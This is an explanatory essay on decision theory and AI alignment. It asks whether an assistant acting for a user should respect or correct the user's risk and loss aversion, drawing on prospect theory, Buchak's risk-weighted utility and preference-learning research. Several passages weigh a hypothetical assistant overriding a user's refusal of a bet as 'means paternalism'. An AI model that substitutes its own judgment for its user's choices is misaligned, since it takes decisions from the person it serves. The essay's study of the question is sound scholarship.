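# Should an AI assistant respect or correct a person's attitudes to risk and loss?

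## What are risk and loss attitudes, and what choice do they force on an assistant?

An attitude to risk is a person's readiness to give up some certainty for the chance of a better outcome. An attitude to loss is the weight a person gives to ending up worse off than before, compared with ending up better off. People show both when they buy insurance, choose between medical treatments or decide where to put their savings. Because of these attitudes, two people who want the same things and agree on the odds can still choose differently. Financial advisers and doctors have long had to deal with such differences. Designers of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision) now do too, because an agent that chooses under uncertainty applies some attitude to risk, whether or not anyone chose it.

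Suppose a user turns down a bet on a fair coin that would win them £150 on heads and lose them £100 on tails. Their AI assistant, which has authority over some of their money, keeps getting offers on the same terms and must decide whether to accept them. Each bet brings in 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 100 = £25 on average, which the assistant would forgo by refusing. An assistant that was risk-neutral about money, meaning that it ranked options by the expected amount of money and ignored the spread of outcomes, would accept every time, even though the user refused the same bet.

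The standard theory of rational choice under risk starts from the same kind of sum and puts utility in place of money. The expected utility of an option A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + … + pₙ × u(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the possible outcomes, p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities, and u is the person's utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. According to this theory, a rational person picks the option with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the average of some utility function. One condition is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another is independence, which means that mixing A and B each with the same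 chance of some third option should not reverse the preference between them.

### Why the user might have refused

The simplest explanation is that an extra pound is worth less to the user the more money they have. Each pound of the £150 gain then adds less utility than each pound of the £100 loss takes away. Economists represent this with a utility function that flattens as wealth rises, and call the flattening curvature. Curvature can lead a user to refuse the bet, but for a bet this small it has to be severe. Suppose utility is the logarithm of total wealth, a common textbook choice on which an extra pound matters half as much to someone twice as rich. A user with £20,000 would then find the bet as good as a sure gift of about £24.61, only 39 pence less than the bet's average gain of £25. With this utility function, only a user with less than £300 in total wealth would refuse.

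Suppose instead that the user would get as much good from the last of those pounds as from the first, and still says no. This is pure risk aversion, the caution that remains after accounting for the possibility that further units of a good may be worth less to the person. The philosopher Johanna Thoma isolates it in *Merely Means Paternalist?* (2023) with the example of the Cookie Monster, who values every cookie equally, however many he has already eaten. Given a choice between 47 cookies for certain and a coin toss for 100 cookies or none, he takes the 47. His certainty equivalent for the toss, the sure amount he finds exactly as good as the gamble, is 45. His cousin, Cookie Aficionado, values cookies the same way, but her certainty equivalent is 50. Both can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. An economist who fits a utility function to the Monster's choices will draw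 a flattening curve and wrongly interpret him as valuing later cookies less.

Writers on this subject use "utility" in two ways, which causes a good deal of confusion. For Thoma, a utility function that fits someone's choices may have pure caution mixed into it. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, mostly treat utility as the measure of how much a person values an outcome. On their usage, an expected-utility maximiser has no room for pure caution at all. They compare a coin toss that wins 10 units of utility or loses 1 with a toss that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected utility of 4.5, so the maximiser must be indifferent between them, and hardly anyone is. (Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, a rival theory of rational choice, gives pure caution its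 own place in the formula.)

The user may also not be thinking about total wealth at all. A bet can look like two possible bank balances, or it can look like a gain and a loss, and in the second case the loss may simply count for more. This is loss aversion, and it is one part of prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992 as an account of how people do choose, with no claim that they ought to choose that way. For a bet with one possible gain and one possible loss, it comes to this:

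V = w⁺(p) × v(G) − λ × w⁻(q) × v(L)

V is the score of the bet, and the person accepts if V is above zero. G is the gain and L is the size of the loss, both measured from a reference point, usually what the person has now. The function v turns an amount into a value, and each extra pound typically adds a little less value than the one before. The probabilities of the gain and the loss are p and q, and the functions w⁺ and w⁻ turn them into the weights the person in effect gives them. λ (lambda) is the strength of loss aversion. When λ = 1, a loss counts as much as a gain of the same size.

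In a simplified version, each extra pound won or lost counts as much as the last, probabilities are taken at face value, and λ = 2. The bet then scores 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −25. This user would pay up to £12.50 to avoid a bet that yields £25 on average. A user with any λ above 1.5 would refuse it.

Values of λ near 2 are ordinary. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked 25 graduate students how large a win would make up for an even chance of losing $100. The median answer was $202, and the median λ they fitted was 2.25. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and got a mean of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102. That narrow interval applies only to the average. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters*, found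 vast differences between studies in their estimates of the theory's parameters, and the best predictors of those differences were the experimental set-up and the method of measurement. So λ = 2 is a sensible estimate for people in general but a weak guess about a particular user.

Probability weighting, represented by w⁺ and w⁻, means giving an outcome more or less weight in a choice than its probability alone would give it. Tversky and Kahneman's students valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at a median of $14, nearly three times its average payoff, and a 95% chance at only $78. Their attitudes to risk reversed for losses. They would pay $8 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100, but they valued a 95% chance of losing $100 at minus $84, so they would rather take that gamble than accept a sure loss of $90. Of the 25 students, 22 showed this whole pattern. "Risk-averse" is therefore a poor label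 for many people, because they avoid some risks and seek out others.

Loss aversion (λ) is a likelier explanation than probability weighting when someone refuses an even-odds bet with a possible loss, such as the coin toss. Weighting alone could lead to a refusal. A user who gave the win a weight of 0.35 and the loss 0.65 would score the bet at 0.35 × 150 − 0.65 × 100 = −12.5 and refuse it without any loss aversion. But all 25 students in Tversky and Kahneman's study gave an even chance less than half the full weight, for both gains and losses. The median estimates put the weights at about 0.42 for the win and 0.45 for the loss. With those weights and no loss aversion, the bet would score roughly +18. Weighting matters more for lottery tickets and insurance.

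Finally, the user may be wrong about the coin. Someone who believes that heads comes up 35% of the time will calculate 0.35 × 150 − 0.65 × 100 = −12.5 and refuse the bet. The user with lopsided weights does the same calculation, so the arithmetic can't distinguish them. An assistant might be able to distinguish them in conversation, because learning that the coin is fair gives the mistaken user a reason to take the bet, whereas the other user already knew it was fair.

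### How common caution is

In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), Charles Holt and Susan Laury ran what has become a standard test of risk attitudes. They gave each subject a list of ten choices between a safer lottery, paying $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, paying $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize was the same for both lotteries, starting at 10% in the first row and rising by 10 percentage points per row to 100% in the last. Someone who is risk-neutral about money takes the safer lottery four times and then switches. Holt and Laury classed those who switched later as risk-averse and those who switched earlier as risk-loving. They also ran the list with every prize multiplied by 20, sometimes for real cash and sometimes hypothetically.

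| Stakes | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-loving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, paid in cash | 66% | 26% | 8% |
| 20 times higher, paid in cash | 81% | 13% | 6% |
| 20 times higher, hypothetical | 56% | 29% | 15% |

Across these conditions, 56–81% of subjects were risk-averse, 13–29% were risk-neutral and 6–15% were risk-loving. The lowest share of risk-averse subjects came from hypothetical choices. Of the 93 people who answered the high-stakes list both hypothetically and for real money, 44 were more cautious with real money and 7 were less cautious. An assistant that learned about its user only from hypothetical questions would probably underestimate the user's caution.

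Larger real prizes also made many of the same people more cautious. Of the 150 subjects who played for them, 84 made more safe choices than they had at low stakes, and 20 made fewer. They had all seen the low-stakes list first, so the order may have contributed to the shift. One standard utility curve, fitted to the roughly five safe choices people made at low stakes, predicts nine at twenty times those stakes, but the actual average was six. Holt and Laury got a good fit with a more flexible curve, but that doesn't show why the subjects were cautious. None of the prizes was a loss, so the test gives an assistant little evidence about how its user will feel about losing £100.

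### An end, a means or a mistake

Even if an assistant knows roughly how cautious a user is, it must still decide how to treat that caution, such as a preference to respect or a mistake to correct. These interpretations lead to different actions.

The caution might be one of the user's ends, something the user cares about for its own sake. Thoma's examples include the anxiety of uncertainty, the thrill of gambling, and a concern with the probability of avoiding any loss. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a financial adviser who stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on an extremely risky bet and wins, leaving the client slightly richer than a safer investment would have. If avoiding such risks was one of the things the client wanted, the adviser has still deprived them of something. An assistant that treated the user's caution as an end would count the risk, or the possible loss,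 in the coin toss as bad in itself and turn the bet down. At λ = 2 it would decline until the prize exceeded £200. Ordinary curvature is also, without much controversy, a matter of what the user values. If extra pounds really do less for the user, any sensible assistant allows for that.

Or the user may care only about the money and be cautious as a way of getting it. Cookie Monster and Cookie Aficionado have identical ends and pursue them differently, and Thoma thinks neither is irrational. She compares such cases to two roads that lead to the same place equally well. An assistant that accepts the user's caution as a permissible means could decline the bet for this user and accept it for a bolder user with the same ends. Thoma favours this approach, called deference, in which the assistant chooses for a person using that person's own attitude to risk. But accepting that the user's caution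 is permissible doesn't strictly require deference. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that if risk attitudes are only strategies, an assistant might use a different strategy to get what the user wants and still count as well aligned with the user. In their example, Nate and Kate both value a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a dull one, and both put their chance of getting a table there at 50%. Nate tries his luck, and Kate books the dull one. An assistant that sent Kate to queue at the fashionable restaurant would be acting on her tastes and beliefs, but she might reasonably feel that it had not acted for her.

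The remaining possibility is that the user has made a mistake, and that refusing the bet serves neither the user's ends nor any reasonable way of pursuing them. A false belief about the coin is an easy case. The assistant gives the true odds and asks again or, if it can't ask, works from the true odds itself. The user's λ is a contested case. The user may care more about losing £100 than about gaining it, or the word "lose" may lead the user to give the £100 more weight than the user's own values warrant. An assistant that accepted the second explanation would set λ back to 1, score the bet at +25 and take it, against the user's choice. This is called means paternalism because it overrides a person's choice of means, for the person's good, while accepting the person's ends.

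A single refusal can call for more than one of these verdicts, because it can have more than one cause. A user with λ = 1.4 might also think the coin lands heads only 45% of the time. The bet then scores 0.45 × 150 − 0.55 × 1.4 × 100 = −9.5, so the user refuses it. Correcting the belief while leaving the loss aversion unchanged raises the score to 75 − 70 = +5. The assistant then has grounds to take the bet for this user without deciding whether loss aversion is a value or an error. If λ were 2, the same correction would raise the score only to −25, and the assistant would have to decide which it is.

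## Does a model that predicts a person's choices also say what the person values?

A model of someone's choices can forecast what the person will do, and it can help an assistant decide what to do on the person's behalf. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had both uses in mind in 2000 when they set out inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works backwards from behaviour to a reward function (a score for how good each outcome is) that would explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that they wanted models of how people and animals learn, as well as rewards for building agents that act successfully. For forecasting, only the accuracy of the predictions matters. If λ = 2 predicts a user's refusals better than λ = 1, it gives the better forecasting model. Accurate predictions are not enough for an assistant acting for the user, because two models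 can make identical forecasts and still imply different conclusions about what the assistant should do.

### Forecasting a person's choices

Suppose a self-driving car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. As a human driver approaches the yellow light, the car needs to know whether the driver will stop. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues used an online questionnaire to ask 30 people to imagine being the driver, on the way to return a rental car. Running a red light would cost them $500, and stopping would make them late and bring a fine. The chance of the light turning red was 95% in one version and 5% in the other. At 5%, accelerating had the higher expected reward, but most people chose to stop, whether they had eight seconds to decide or as long as they liked.

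Kwon and colleagues fitted two models to the answers. The usual model in robotics treats people as noisily rational, which means that the probability of an action rises with its expected reward:

P(action) ∝ exp(θ × expected reward)

In the first model, θ sets how reliably the person picks the better action. This model can never give the worse action a higher probability than the better one, so when most people choose the worse action, its best forecast is 50–50. The second model, which used prospect theory, predicted choices no better than the first when the light usually turned red, but much better when the light rarely did. In the fitted version of the second model, drivers overweighted the chance of a red light and undervalued getting through.

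A second experiment used a robot arm that helped people stack cups. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. In the lab, ten people built the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the arm used the prospect-theory model, it got in their way less and they finished sooner. Kwon and colleagues call the stable tower a suboptimal choice and attribute it to cognitive bias. That seems harsh, since choosing certainty gives up only one point in 21 on average. But the arm only has to reach for the right cup, which it can do whether or not the person's choice is a mistake. If it were building the tower for the person, its choice of tower would depend on whether it treated their preference for certainty as a mistake.

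### Why behaviour does not settle the goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone can't settle what a person values, even with unlimited data. They assumed an observer who already knows the person's entire policy, π, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The observer must split π into a reward function R, which represents the person's goals, and a planner p, which represents how the person turns goals into actions, biases included. A pair (p, R) fits the data if p(R) = π.

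Any reward function can be made to fit a person's choices by pairing it with a planner that ignores it and always produces π, the person's actual behavior. Such a planner is implausible, but it predicts everything the person does.

Choosing the simplest pair that fits a person's choices may not reveal what the person values. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Running p on R gives π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π. Some absurd pairs come very close to that limit because they consist of π and a few extra lines of code. In one, the person has no goals and simply acts. In another, the person's only goal at each moment is to do whatever they in fact do. A sensible pair has to contain much more, such as how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect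 sensible pairs to be longer, though they argue for this step and don't prove it.

They also took a sensible pair of goals and method of choosing, and reversed both, so that the person wants the opposite of what we thought and chooses the worst way of getting it. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same. The program is hardly longer in any reasonable programming language, so we can't even use simplicity to tell a person's goals from their opposites.

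The same thing happens with the user who has λ = 2 and refuses the £150 coin toss. The double weight on losses may be part of the user's goals or a mistake in how the user chooses. Either way, the user takes an even-odds bet only when the gain is more than twice the loss, and the two accounts also predict the same choices at any other odds. The table shows what the assistant should do under each account, and under the reversed version of the first.

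| Even-odds bet | What the user does | If loss aversion is one of the user's goals | If loss aversion is a mistake in choosing | If goals and choosing are both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win £90 or lose £100 | Refuses | Refuse | Refuse | Take |
| Win £150 or lose £100 | Refuses | Refuse | Take | Take |
| Win £250 or lose £100 | Takes | Take | Take | Refuse |

Nobody would believe the last column, but there is a real disagreement between the two before it for every prize between £100 and £200. Simplicity doesn't help us choose between them either, because both accounts contain the same number, 2, and differ only in where it appears.

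Designers often settle this question without noticing when they choose a model. A noisily rational model cannot represent systematic error, so it attributes loss aversion to the user's goals, whereas Kwon and colleagues' model attributes it to how the user chooses. If the model's assumption is wrong, the algorithm still gives a definite answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the reward implied by a standard noisy-choice model stays well defined in that case, but need not be the person's own.

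### What could break the tie

Inferring what a person values from their choices also requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a claim about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational. We can't get such an assumption from observation. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

One such assumption is that people are right about what they value. The assistant could ask the user whether losing £100 really matters twice as much as winning it, and believe the answer. Asking is probably the best place to start, but people's answers can change. Armstrong and Mindermann point to a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people what the rational choice was in a puzzle about risk, then argued for one answer. Some participants changed their minds. An assistant that relies on the user's word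 has to decide whether to use the answer given before the argument or the one given after it.

Choices without risk help to isolate curvature. If the user would work an extra hour for £15 just as readily with another £1,000 in the bank, the value of an extra pound probably doesn't fall fast enough to explain the refusal. Such choices help less with loss aversion, which can affect sure trades too, as when an owner wants more for a mug than they would have paid for it. They are also behaviour, which π already includes. They become evidence about goals if the assistant assumes that the user chooses well when nothing is uncertain.

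*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests assuming that people make errors because they have limited time and attention, which they use sensibly. A refusal after a week's thought would then be better evidence of what a person values than a snap refusal. By the same reasoning, people who had no time limit when they chose to stop at the light in Kwon and colleagues' questionnaire gave a little evidence that they wanted to be cautious, though they may not have used the extra time. Armstrong and Mindermann had doubted that anyone could make a related idea work in practice.

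An assistant could also experiment on the user, but this seems least useful for loss aversion, where it's most needed. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that some biased users act exactly like unbiased users in a different environment. For example, someone who notices only 80% of the successes of an option that works half the time will act like an unbiased person whose option works 40% of the time. Deliberately making the option fail can expose confirmation bias, because a biased user explains the failures away and carries on. But the same test can miss a fixed distortion, which stays the same whatever the user believes. The paper's theorems aren't about loss aversion, but a λ that always stays at 2 looks more like a fixed distortion than like confirmation bias.

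Finally, the assistant could study the user's choices where the goal is already known. Suppose the user is told only to maximise their average score in a practice game, but still refuses favourable bets. Refusing them is a mistake given that goal, and the assistant could correct for the same mistake elsewhere if the user chooses the same way in games and in life.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tried this approach on simulated agents moving around a grid with rewards and penalties. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the chance of slipping off course. None was loss-averse. A neural network had to learn how each kind of agent planned and infer its rewards. One version trained on 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 more.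 Another had no examples with known rewards and started from a network that imitated a perfect planner, on the assumption that the agents were nearly rational. Shah and colleagues then had a perfect planner pursue the inferred rewards and measured how much of the true reward it collected.

The version with known rewards collected 89.5% on average, and the version that assumed near-rationality collected about 86%. The same kind of network collected 79.7% when it treated every agent as noisily rational and 67.0% when it treated them as perfectly rational, so learning the biases worked better than assuming there were none. But the network planned poorly, and an exact planner that assumed perfect rationality did better than the versions that learned the biases, on every kind of bias, when the agents acted without random noise. With noise, the exact planner's score fell as low as 8.7%.

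A model can predict an agent's choices well while learning almost nothing about what the agent wants. Shah and colleagues found this when they dropped the assumption that the agent is nearly rational and let the network learn planning and rewards together from scratch. It predicted 72.4% of a perfect agent's moves on new grids, more than any other version, but recovered only 2.6% of the maximum reward. The version with an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, though it predicted only 25.7% of the moves, partly because several moves are often equally good.

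Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, have since come close to a perfect score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. Their network learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples labelled with the true rewards. For the coin toss, someone would still have to decide whether losing £100 is twice as bad as winning £100 is good before labelling the user's refusal.

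In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) face a similar difficulty with the human comparisons that developers use to train chatbots. They have a language model estimate how likely each comparison is to reflect a cognitive bias, and they give the suspect ones less weight. Their test questions have right answers. One asks whether Linda, a former student activist, is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist, and most people wrongly pick the second. Horter and colleagues also count sensitivity to losses among the biases that may distort feedback, but being sensitive to losses doesn't break any rule of probability.

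When an assistant does know a person's bias, it can learn more about what they value. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two nearby rewards they prefer, while an over-optimistic person heads for their favourite and so reveals it. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary experiments on a robot that moves among people. When the preferences came from risk-sensitive users, a learner that assumed prospect theory recovered their rewards much better than one that assumed expected utility. This is good evidence for using the right model of choice, but scoring the learners requires knowing the true reward, which isn't available for real users.

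### Prospect theory as a training objective

Prospect theory has also found its way into the training of language models. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains a model on responses that people have marked as desirable or undesirable. It scores each response y to a prompt x like this:

r = log(probability of y under the model in training ÷ probability of y under a reference model)

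value = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) if y is desirable, or λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is undesirable

The reference point, z₀, is the average of r over the model's own responses. The function σ is an S-shaped curve, steep near the reference point and flat far from it, and β sets how quickly it flattens. Training raises the total value, which makes desirable responses more probable and undesirable ones less probable. The weights λ_D and λ_U replace λ. Ethayarajh and colleagues left out probability weighting because people never see the full range of responses a model might give.

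Using this method, one model scored 53.5% on a set of school maths problems, against 40.0% using a leading alternative. Replacing the S-curve with a straight line cut the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 6.1%.

The details of this method suggest that it doesn't endorse loss aversion. The weights on desirable and undesirable responses, λ_D and λ_U, are equal by default. After adjusting for the number of examples of each kind, Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving desirable responses between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of undesirable ones, because that does best on most benchmarks. They suggest giving undesirable responses more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic output. The curve is meant to capture how people perceive a response, but they think people almost certainly judge text differently from gambles over money. The "gains" and "losses" are changes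 in the probability of text, so the formula gives a model no particular reason to be careful with a user's £100. The method uses a theory of human choice to get responses that people approve of, and its success is little evidence about whether their loss aversion deserves respect. Later work has taken the method further from gambling. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual, and *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) adapts the same family of objectives to continuous control.

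### Doubts about preferences as the target

All these methods assume that the user has definite goals for the assistant to find. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt this, arguing that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so a record of choices leaves out information the assistant needs to act as the person would wish in a new case. They would have an assistant follow standards for what a good assistant does, agreed by the people it affects, instead of maximising the satisfaction of its user's preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up their critique and objects that current training treats preferences as uniform and unchanging. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), preferences exist at several levels and form partly during the interaction, so it is unclear which level the assistant should follow. For example, a user might refuse a bet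 today but also want their savings to grow as fast as possible over ten years.

If that's right, the user may have had no settled view about losing £100 until the assistant asked, and the wording of the question may have helped to create one. This is a good reason to distrust any λ fitted to a few refusals. But a standard for good assistants would still have to specify what a good assistant does when its user refuses a bet worth £25 on average.

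## Is it rational to avoid risk more than the value of the outcomes explains?

If pure risk aversion were always irrational, an assistant could allow for what each outcome is worth to the user and treat any remaining caution as a mistake, without working out what kind of caution it was. Expected utility theory supports this policy if utility measures how much a person values an outcome. In a review of Lara Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, Briggs (2015) calls expected utility the reigning orthodoxy among decision theorists and counts risk neutrality among its central commitments. Buchak's book argues that the orthodoxy is too strict. Much of the dispute concerns a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953.

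### Two choices that no utilities fit

*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022) presents the choices as a lottery with 100 tickets. A person picks an option and then draws a ticket.

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| B | $1m | $5m | $0 |
| C | $0 | $1m | $1m |
| D | $0 | $5m | $0 |

Option A pays $1 million for certain. B gives an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. C gives an 11% chance of $1 million, and D gives a 10% chance of $5 million. Most people prefer A to B, and most prefer D to C.

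No set of utilities allows both preferences. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. An expected-utility maximiser who prefers A to B must have

u(1) > 0.89 × u(1) + 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0)

and, taking 0.89 × u(1) from both sides,

0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0).

If the same person prefers D to C, then

0.10 × u(5) + 0.90 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(1) + 0.89 × u(0)

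and, taking 0.89 × u(0) from both sides,

0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(1).

The two results contradict each other, so it doesn't help to make the utility curve flatter or steeper.

The preferences break the independence axiom, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions. On tickets 90 to 100, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. On the other 89 tickets, A and B both pay $1 million, while C and D both pay nothing. According to independence, swapping one shared prize for another should not reverse anyone's preference. The statistician Leonard Savage called a closely related rule the sure-thing principle. His example was a businessman who would buy a property if the Republican won the next election and also if the Democrat won, and who should therefore buy it without waiting for the result. Similarly, the choice between A and B makes no difference if one of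 the first 89 tickets is drawn, so only the other eleven tickets should matter, and on those the choice is the same in both pairs.

That is a strong argument, but people usually choose A for an understandable reason, which is that only A guarantees a prize. Someone choosing between C and D will probably get nothing either way, so they may as well accept one more percentage point of risk for a prize five times as large.

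### Buchak's third ingredient

Buchak's theory allows for this reasoning. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) illustrates it with a choice between a dull, stable job, worth 4 units of utility, and a job at a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (utility 4), a 29% chance of great success (utility 6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (utility 7). Its expected utility is 4.01, so an expected-utility maximiser would slightly prefer it.

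We can get the same 4.01 by adding up improvements. The worker gets at least 1 for certain. They have an 80% chance of getting at least 3 more, a 30% chance of at least 2 more on top of that, and a 1% chance of a final 1. The sum is 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1. Buchak's proposal is that people may weight each improvement by a function of its probability, r, instead of by the probability itself. If x₁ is the worst outcome and xₙ the best, the risk-weighted expected utility is

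REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The risk function r starts at r(0) = 0, ends at r(1) = 1 and never falls in between. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², it gives improvements proportionally less weight the less likely they are, and the start-up scores 3.10, well below the stable job. With this function, a gamble's score equals the average result of trying it twice and keeping the worse result. A bolder worker whose r(p) is the square root of p would score the start-up at 4.88.

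With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, the Allais options score as follows.

| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.09 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 |

A now beats B, and D beats C. With this risk function, any utility between 1.21 and 2.99 for the $5 million gives the same two preferences.

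Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, treats a person's risk attitude, r, as separate from their beliefs and desires. It measures how much they take account of what happens in an option's worse states compared with its better ones. So the cautious worker doesn't overestimate the start-up's chance of failing, and wants the same things as a bolder worker with the same utilities. Someone who knows what they want and how likely each option is to produce it must still decide how far a better worst case makes up for a poorer best case. An expected-utility maximiser has also decided this, by setting r(p) = p. Ahmed points out in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that Buchak accepts maximising expected utility as sufficient for rationality and denies only that it is necessary. On Buchak's account, Cookie Monster, who values a coin toss for 100 cookies at 45, has r(0.5) = 0.45, and so structures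 the pursuit of cookies differently from his cousin.

Buchak does set some limits on risk aversion. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, explains that on Buchak's view of means-end reasoning, improving any possible outcome must count in a gamble's favour, though not necessarily in proportion to its probability. This excludes maximin, the rule of judging options only by their worst outcome, because someone who follows it ignores improvements to any other outcome. But Easwaran shows that a rule can give the worst outcome infinite weight, so that it takes priority over all the others, and still count improvements to those others. The requirement therefore does little to prevent extreme caution.

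### Planning ahead and refusing information

Breaking independence can cost people money when they face several choices. The philosopher James Joyce gives the example of Jacob, who values every dollar equally and has the risk function r(p) = p². One bookmaker offers him, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 if an event with a 30% probability occurs. Jacob values the bet at 0.3² × $1 = 9 cents and declines. Another bookmaker offers him 50 cents to take the opposite side and pay $1 if the event occurs. Jacob values this obligation at −$1 + 0.7² × $1 = −51 cents and declines again. He would have made 40 cents whatever happened if he had accepted both offers.

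Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, answers that Jacob goes wrong only if he ignores later offers. If he knows about both offers, he should compare whole plans, and the best plan is to buy both bets. If he doesn't know about the later offer, he misses some free money, but he never knowingly turns it down. This seems right as far as it goes. Expected-utility maximisers also have to take future choices into account, though Jacob's attitude to risk gives him more reason to do so.

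This kind of risk aversion can also lead someone who plans ahead to refuse free information. In a 2015 paper on the costs of giving up the sure-thing principle, Briggs considers Rhoda, who has r(p) = p² and, using the utilities above, prefers A to B. Before she chooses, someone offers to tell her whether the ticket is one of the first 89 and to pay her a dollar for listening. If it is, A and B pay the same. If it isn't, A still gives her $1 million, but B now gives her a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, which scores (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65 against 1 for A, so she would switch to B. Rhoda foresees this, and for her, accepting the information amounts to getting B plus a dollar, which she likes less than A. So she turns down both the information and the dollar, even though she could have listened, taken the dollar and kept A.

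Buchak's reply depends on whether we think of a person as a series of selves or as one person who lasts through time. If Rhoda is a series of selves, each of which decides for itself, the present Rhoda can't choose "listen and keep A", because a later Rhoda controls half of that plan. The result is unfortunate, as it can be when two people each act sensibly, but neither self has acted irrationally. If Rhoda is one person who lasts through time, she can adopt the whole plan and stick to it. Briggs objects that a plan is available if Rhoda can carry out every step of it, even if she can't choose it all at any single moment. Buchak concedes that her theory can't be combined with both planning around predictions of one's later choices and holding the person to standards of rationality over time.

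Rhoda can avoid the loss by sticking to the plan and keeping A. But when she learns that the ticket is one of the last eleven, she prefers B, so keeping A means acting against her preference at that moment. If the plan has instead changed her preference, then she no longer has the attitude to risk that she set out to defend. I don't think this shows that Rhoda's caution is a mistake, but it is a real problem that an expected-utility maximiser doesn't face.

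### Accuracy and effort

In the blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), Richard Pettigrew argues that anyone who departs from expected utility has preferences that don't match their estimates of what each option is worth. Buchak illustrates the argument with a fair coin. A bet on heads gives 100 units of utility if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, a bet on tails does the reverse, and not betting gives 50. An expected-utility maximiser values all three options at 50, while Rhoda values each bet at 25. If the coin lands heads, the maximiser's squared errors on the two bets add up to 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000, and Rhoda's to 5,625 + 625 = 6,250. The totals are the same if it lands tails, so Rhoda's estimates are further from the truth either way.

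Buchak replies that Rhoda is ranking options by how well they serve her ends, not trying to estimate anything. She argues that adding up errors as if they all mattered equally assumes that good and bad outcomes should have equal weight, which is the point in dispute. This answers the charge of irrationality, but Buchak accepts that her theory can't treat a person as simply trying to estimate accurately what an option will turn out to be worth.

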